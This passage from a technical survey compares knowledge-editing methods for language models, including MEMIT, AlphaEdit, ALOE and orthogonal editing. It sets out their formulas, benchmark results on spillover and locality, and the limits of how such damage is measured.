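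A later method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, give the formula behind this family of methods. If the columns of K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ holds keys for knowledge to preserve, the change is

ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This update is a least-squares compromise between the old associations and the new ones. With a single edit, it has the same direction as ROME's update but moves the output only a fraction c/(1 + c) of the way to v*, where c = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. If c is 9, the output moves 90% of the way.

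### Changing the object and changing the relation

ROME and MEMIT change which object the model gives for a subject and a relation. An engineer could also try to change which relation the model gives for a subject and an object. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of edit on 21,919 facts. For example, suppose an edit should change Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. The object edit trains the model to answer a question about Lyon's twin city with "Manila". The relation edit trains it to complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city", and to stop giving that answer for Lyon and Beirut.

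They scored each edit on both kinds of prompt by how often the intended answer became more probable than the alternative. The margin is the average difference between the two probabilities, in percentage points. KN ("knowledge neurons") adjusts a few selected MLP neurons.

| Edit | Object prompts, success | Relation prompts, success | Relation prompts, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME on the object, GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 96.1% | 0.17 |
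| ROME on the relation, GPT-2 XL | 27.9% | 100.0% | 86.7 |
| KN on the relation, GPT-2 XL | 22.5% | 97.5% | 0.12 |
| ROME on the object, GPT-J | 100.0% | 91.4% | 0.13 |
| ROME on the relation, GPT-J | 31.0% | 100.0% | 98.5 |

After a relation edit, the model identifies Lyon and Manila as twin cities but usually doesn't name Manila when asked for Lyon's twin city. On their own sample of similar facts, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL ranks the new object above the original in about 21% of cases before any edit. A score of 22 to 28% therefore indicates almost no effect.

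The high scores in the other direction are probably misleading. An object edit seems to carry over to relation prompts in 96% of cases, but the margin is a fraction of a percentage point. KN's relation edit scores 97.5% with an equally small margin, even though it seems, from its object score, to have barely changed the model. GPT-2 XL may well have preferred the intended relation in most of these prompts before any edit. The results don't include scores for the unedited model, which would show whether it did.

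Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, conclude from these results that models store entities and relations separately. Their editing figures are the same as in the earlier paper, apart from added results for MEMIT in GPT-J, so they aren't an independent confirmation. In the added results, a relation edit scored 100% on relation prompts and 19% on object prompts.

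The conclusion also goes further than the experiment supports. The two prompts differ in wording, in how they end and in the kind of word the model must produce, so an edit tied to one could easily fail to affect the other even if the model used a single store for both. The edits also aren't fully logically equivalent, since a city can have several twins and adding Manila doesn't require removing Beirut.

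The rest of Wei and colleagues' evidence comes from causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Wang and colleagues used. They added noise to the words for the relation in 1,207 factual prompts, using GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs near the end of the network recovered much of the answer, and so did restoring attention outputs in the middle layers, at the last of the noised tokens. When they froze the attention modules in layers 10 to 20 at their noisy values, restoration helped much less. They infer that both attention modules and MLPs store relational knowledge.

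Attention could produce the same result by only carrying the relation to where the model uses it. Wang and colleagues' transplants showed that a relation signal reaches the end of the prompt by the middle layers. Restoring a component that only carries the relation repairs the answer as well as restoring one that stores it.

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers tracing identifies are not reliably the ones where edits work best, and Li, Xu and Xu (2026) note in *ALOE* that localisation does not necessarily identify the most editable layer. One possible reason is the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found behind some of ROME's edits.

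Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a relation edit affects other relations. They did test object prompts about neighbouring subjects, and GPT-2 XL scored 77.9% after ROME's relation edits, close to the 78.7% that Liu and colleagues report for the unedited model. This is weak evidence of isolation, because the edits hardly changed the model's answers to object prompts about the edited subject, such as Lyon, and so would be unlikely to change its answers about a neighbouring subject, such as Cairo.

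### Protecting chosen inputs

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, adds an explicit guarantee for chosen inputs. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, describe it as a refinement of methods such as ROME and MEMIT. The editor collects the keys of inputs whose outputs should stay the same and removes from the weight change everything that responds to them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the preserved keys, then

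P = I − QQᵀ

ΔW_protected = ΔW P

For any preserved key k, Pk is zero, so the MLP's output for k stays exactly as it was.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect on a rank-one edit. Let the edited key be (1, 0) and the preserved key (0.6, 0.8), and let C be the identity matrix. Plain ROME gives b = (1, 0), so the preserved input receives 0.6 of the edit. To keep the edit at full strength without changing the output for the preserved input, b must be (1, −0.75). The protected edit to Davis's instrument had the same numbers, but it avoided directions that another relation reads from the hidden state, whereas this edit avoids preserved inputs regardless of what is asked about them.

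For this reason, AlphaEdit can't protect another fact about the same subject when the name comes first in the prompt. If the editor adds the key at "Davis" to the preserved set, Pk* is zero, so the edit changes neither the target fact nor the other one.

Inputs outside the span of the preserved keys are not protected either, and the projection can increase the edit's effect on them. In the same example, a key at (0.8, −0.6) would receive 0.8 times the original edit but 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 times the protected one.

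The guarantee also leaves less room for the edit as the editor preserves more inputs, because their keys span more of the space. With enough inputs, no direction remains. The editor can then use directions in which the preserved keys hardly vary, but this makes the guarantee approximate.

### Two thousand edits later

Small effects on unrelated keys add up over many edits. Suppose 2,000 edits each act on the same unrelated key at 0.01 of their full strength. Their combined effect is about √2000 × 0.01, or 0.45 of a full edit, if they write in random directions, and 20 times a full edit if they all write in the same direction.

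Rizwan and colleagues measured the accumulated damage after 2,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B. They took the edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of invented facts, and used two sets of prompts to test the model on facts about other subjects. The first set reused the edit's wording with a new name. For the second, another language model made the wording as different from the edit's as it could.

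| Change after 2,000 edits | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose most probable next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability moved, among the top 20 tokens before and after | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Prompts with an inserted answer among the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Prompts with an inserted answer among the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Shared wording makes spillover worse, as the paper emphasises, but the gap between the columns is only seven percentage points. About half of the prompts changed even when they shared little wording with the edit, so most of the disturbance has some other source.

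The edits seem mostly to have disrupted the model's predictions in general, rather than made the new facts turn up in the wrong places. Only about 2% of the prompts had one of the relation's inserted answers among the top 20 tokens. A changed token isn't always an error, since the model may have switched between two acceptable continuations, and the measurements don't include how many answers were right before and after the edits. The results also come from one method on one model, with no count at, say, 100 edits to show how the damage grew.

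### Learning where an edit should act

Li and colleagues separate two problems that ROME's formula combines: choosing the inputs (the address problem) and choosing the output (the write problem). In a rank-one edit, b is the address, but it isn't trained to distinguish a rewording of the question from a different question. The edit also acts in proportion to a key's overlap with b, so a key that overlaps only slightly still receives a small part of the edit.

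Their method, ALOE, gives each edit i a trained address aᵢ, a threshold τᵢ and a steepness αᵢ. For an MLP activation h, scaled to length 1 as h̄, the edit adds gᵢ(h) times its write vector, where

gᵢ(h) = max(σ(αᵢ(aᵢ·h̄ − τᵢ)) − 0.001, 0) / 0.999

and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a threshold of 0.5 and a steepness of 20, a match of 0.7 opens the gate to about 0.98. A match of 0.1 gives σ(−8) = 0.0003, which is below the cut-off, so the gate stays completely shut. A plain rank-one edit with the same overlap would write a tenth of its vector.

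The training examples include rewordings of the request, which should open the gate, and unrelated prompts, which shouldn't. Others have the same subject but a different relation. ROME's key, taken at the subject's name, can't distinguish these from the request, but ALOE can because it computes its address from the whole request. When the researchers used a key without the entity, 632 edits mapped to only 179 addresses.

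In a test on new subjects, the task was to match each query to its own edit among 16 alternatives about the same subject but with the wrong relation. The trained addresses ranked the correct edit first in 86% of cases, compared with 31% for raw activations. At the chosen threshold, they wrongly accepted 4% of negatives. This is direct evidence that an activation can distinguish relations of one subject well enough to control an edit, though it comes from address scores, not the edited model's answers.

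The full method was then tested on streams of 839 to 1,301 edits, across three benchmarks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Success on the original request ranged from 0.955 to 0.999. Locality, which measures how often the model's generated answers to out-of-scope prompts stay exactly the same, ranged from 0.981 to 1.000. On Llama-3.1 8B, AlphaEdit had comparable success after the 839 CounterFact edits (0.982) but a locality of only 0.325.

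But ALOE produced the new fact for only 22 to 47% of reworded questions, compared with 81% for AlphaEdit in the case just mentioned. In the edited Llama, the gate's opening averaged 0.86 for original requests but only 0.057 for rewordings. A gate that rarely opens will leave other facts alone, much as an edit that does nothing scores perfectly on isolation in an attribute test.

How much AlphaEdit's edits affect other facts also depends on the model. On Llama 2, it kept a locality of 1.000 on two of the three benchmarks, and the edited model still answered 80 to 89% of the reworded questions correctly, so AlphaEdit beat ALOE on those two.

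Removing only the method's threshold calibration lowered locality by 96.5 percentage points. Removing only the further training on states from the model's own generated text lowered success by 55 points, because addresses learned from written prompts didn't match the states that arise during generation.

ALOE stores one gate and one write vector per fact, so its size grows with every correction. It doesn't find or use a subspace for "birthplace". Its results suggest that storing each correction as a separate exception can isolate edits from one another without separating the relations themselves.

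### Removing what the facts of a relation share

Editing many facts of one relation together seems harder than editing as many unrelated facts. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT on Llama 3 8B to change 100 facts at a time. It succeeded for 86% of randomly chosen facts, but for only 71% of facts about capitals in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in a mixture of both. They attribute the failures to entanglement, meaning that the sentences about capitals share a template and a concept, and the edits interfere in the directions those sentences share. The facts about capitals came from a language model and the random facts from a translated dataset, so the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

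Their remedy leaves the weights alone and trains small modules that change the hidden states at four layers. To find the shared directions, they took 2,000 sentences with a similar structure but different facts, and kept the four principal components of the hidden states as the columns of U. The edit starts from the difference between the state for a sentence with the desired answer and the state for a sentence with the model's own answer. The method subtracts the shared part:

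Δ_orth = Δ − UUᵀΔ

A trained gate decides at which tokens to apply the result. On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, the percentages for the new method and two weight editors were:

| Method | Edits | Success | Reworded prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 94.6 | 69.6 | 88.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 92.9 | 67.3 |
| Orthogonal editing | 2,000 | 98.7 | 92.2 | 83.1 |
| MEMIT | 5,000 | 96.4 | 76.8 | 86.6 |
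| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 94.1 | 75.2 | 84.7 |
| Orthogonal editing | 5,000 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 76.6 |

After 2,000 edits, orthogonal editing causes much less damage than AlphaEdit at the same level of success. After 5,000, AlphaEdit causes less damage because it now reaches fewer reworded prompts and disturbs fewer neighbours. Methods whose edits reach more reworded prompts generally have more side effects. In the same comparison, ROME had a specificity of 88.0% after 2,000 edits, but a success rate of only 9.6%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the three methods in the table differed by less than two points in specificity after 2,000 edits.

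The projection, which keeps edits out of the shared directions, doesn't seem to protect facts that weren't edited. When Yu and colleagues removed it in a test with 1,000 edits on another benchmark, specificity stayed at 29%, while success fell from 95.5% to 93.3% and accuracy on reworded prompts fell from 92.2% to 88.8%. The projection did reduce interference between the new facts.

The four-dimensional shared subspace is weak evidence that each relation occupies a small subspace, because the researchers chose the number of dimensions. Its components also capture whatever varies most among the sentences, which may be the template or the language as much as the relation.

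### How the test set changes the verdict

All these methods claim to leave other knowledge alone, and the size of the remaining damage depends heavily on who measures it and how. For AlphaEdit on versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| What had to stay the same | Source | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true object stays more probable than the inserted one, for neighbouring subjects | Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 77% (90% before editing) |
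| Hidden states for prompts with noise in their embeddings | Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | cosine similarity of 0.83 |
| Hidden states for related prompts with no fixed answer | Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | cosine similarity of 0.74 |
| The most probable next token, similar wording | Rizwan and colleagues | 2,000 | 43% |
| The most probable next token, different wording | Rizwan and colleagues | 2,000 | 51% |
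| The generated answer to out-of-scope prompts | Li and colleagues | 839 | 0.325 |

The test accounts for part of the spread between rows, but its effect can't be isolated because the studies also used different prompts and numbers of edits. CounterFact's usual specificity score, in the first row, requires only that the true answer be more probable than one particular wrong answer. If the probability of "French" falls from 0.8 to 0.02 and the inserted "English" is at 0.01, the edit passes, although the model may now give a different answer.

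Neighbouring facts also test only for leakage to other subjects with the same relation. After an edit to Lyon's twin cities, for example, they cover Cairo's twin cities but not Lyon's river or region, which share Lyon's key. A method can therefore do well on CounterFact without anyone having checked the facts that a rank-one edit is most likely to damage. An attribute test like Huang and colleagues' would check those facts, and using both tests would cover leakage to other subjects and to other facts about the same subject.

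Liu and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on a list of facts. They took 2,000 CounterFact prompts and added random noise to the input vectors of the subject, the relation or every word, which gave 6,000 altered prompts. They ran each one through the model before and after the model was edited and compared the final token's hidden states. The test needs no correct answers, so it can cover inputs that no benchmark contains.

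The kind of prompt also affects how the methods compare. On neighbouring facts in Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 77.2 and MEMIT 70.1. On the noisy prompts they were practically level, with similarities of 0.833 and 0.837. This suggests that part of AlphaEdit's advantage is specific to the kind of prompt in CounterFact.

The noisy prompts also don't correspond to any text that a person could type. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate, which gives it a length of about 19 in 4,096 dimensions. Whether that is a small or large disturbance depends on the length of the model's ordinary input vectors. A point close to the edited prompt may represent a rewording of it, in which case the answer should change, but the score counts any change as drift. Cosine similarity can also be insensitive when a few very large values dominate the hidden state, as Delisle and Tan found in several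 models.

When the researchers added to AlphaEdit a penalty for changes on such noisy prompts, the similarity in Llama 3 rose only from 0.833 to 0.844. Specificity on ordinary neighbouring facts rose from 77.2% to 80.0%, while success on reworded prompts fell from 91.8% to 90.4%.

A still broader test compares the model's predictions at every position of ordinary text:

drift = average over tokens of KL(p_before, p_after)

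The average divergence between the original and edited models' predictions covers grammar, style and facts that nobody thought to list, but it can hide a large change on a few tokens. If one token in 10,000 depends on a birthplace and the edit causes a divergence of 5 there, the average rises by only 0.0005. Divergence across many tokens would reveal general damage of the kind that Rizwan and colleagues found, but the loss of a single relation could go unnoticed. This measure can therefore supplement tests on a list of facts but can't replace them.

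Such breadth matters even for an edit that its designers understand well. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-one pieces. Each piece has a vector that reads from the activations and a vector that writes the result, like ROME's b and v* − Wk*, but they found these vectors by training on the model's own behaviour. They then changed one piece's write vector by hand, and the model's predictions of emoticons changed as they intended.

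Bushnaq and colleagues' method looks for pieces that are rarely necessary, so that removing any combination of the unnecessary ones leaves the output intact. To test this, they used a program to search for the most harmful combination. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Pieces that seem irrelevant to an input can therefore still change the output drastically when removed in unusual combinations. The researchers don't expect ordinary edits to hit such combinations often. They leave for future work edits that take the other pieces into account to avoid off-target effects.

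### Changes that ought to follow

An edit should also change the facts that follow from the edited one. If it moves Paris to Japan, for example, the model should then place Paris in Asia. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark tests whether edits carry over to such implied facts, and Li and colleagues list the failure to do so as a known fault of current editing methods.

The simplest fact implied by an edit is its reverse. If Emily's husband is now David, then David's wife is now Emily. Language models often fail to infer the reverse of a fact even without edits, a problem known as the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is the parent of B" may be unable to say who B's parent is if the training text never stated the fact in that direction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* that this failure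 results from how a model represents relations, and that the right representation also makes edits spread correctly to implied facts.

The experiments used transformers with 206 million parameters, trained from scratch on an invented world of 1,000 families. Each family has ten members and 36 facts that use eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, the training text left out every fact about fathers and mothers. The model could still work these out. For example, if Emily's son is Ben and her husband is Julian, then Ben's father is Julian.

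All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but many couldn't infer the missing parents. Every model trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, failed. With more weight decay, some models reached nearly perfect accuracy and others still failed, depending on the random start.

To see what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix M_r for each relation and scored every pair of people:

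score = sᵀ M_r o

Here s and o are the hidden states at the two names, and the score should be 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. The form is bilinear, meaning it is linear in s when o is fixed and in o when s is fixed. In the middle layers of a model that could reverse facts, this probe identified the right person in over 95% of cases for families it hadn't seen. The LRE and a plain offset did no better than the 33% expected from guessing within the right family. In a model that couldn't reverse facts, all three probes did poorly.

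The bilinear form is useful because matrix operations can invert and combine relations. Suppose the vector for Emily is (1, 0), the vector for Julian is (0, 1), and M_husband has a single 1 in the first row and second column. The score for "Emily's husband is Julian" is then 1. The transpose of M_husband, which swaps its rows and columns, gives a score of 1 when Julian comes first and Emily second, so it works as the matrix for "wife". Multiplying matrices combines relations, so the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should be the matrix for "father". The matrices from the successful model passed tests of both transposition and multiplication.

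The reversal test is less demanding than it looks, because sᵀMo and oᵀMᵀs are always the same number. A matrix that separates true husbands from false ones will nearly always separate true wives from false ones when transposed. Combining relations provides better evidence, because the fitting doesn't force the product of two matrices to match a third relation.

The bilinear probe is also closer to a linear map than its name suggests. Its score, sᵀMo, is the dot product of Mᵀs with o, so the probe applies a linear map to the subject and compares the result with the hidden state of each candidate. An LRE instead uses a linear map to approximate the state from which the model produces the next word. The bilinear probe also learned about 800,000 parameters per relation from 1,250 people, while the LRE used ten examples and no training.

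Kim and colleagues then edited single facts. In models with the bilinear structure, the edits spread to the reversed and implied facts. In models without it, an edit could succeed without changing the related facts. This is good reason to think that the effect of an edit depends on how the model represents the relation as well as on the editing method. However, the models with the bilinear structure had also learned to infer missing facts in general, and either property could help an edit spread, so the result doesn't establish that the structure is the cause.

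In these invented families, an edit should always spread to related facts, because everybody has one spouse and a wife's son is also her husband's son. If an edit gives Emily a new husband, David, then David must also become the father of her son Ben. For a real Emily who had remarried, the same change to Ben's father would be an error, yet the model's matrices for "husband", "mother" and "father" would be equally consistent in both cases. Whether the change is a ripple or damage depends on whether the edit corrects a mistake about the past or records a new marriage, and neither the weights nor the subspace contains that information.

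No result so far shows that large pretrained models have this structure. Their training text covers thousands of relations unevenly, with exceptions and contradictions, while the synthetic text consisted of short, uniform statements of eight relations that define one another. For family relations, the available evidence suggests that pretrained models lack this structure. Linear maps rarely matched GPT-J's answers about fathers, and Kim and colleagues note that existing methods have to edit the two directions of a fact separately. The relation edits to Lyon and Manila failed in a similar way in pretrained models, because the new fact didn't change the answer to the question about Lyon's twin city.
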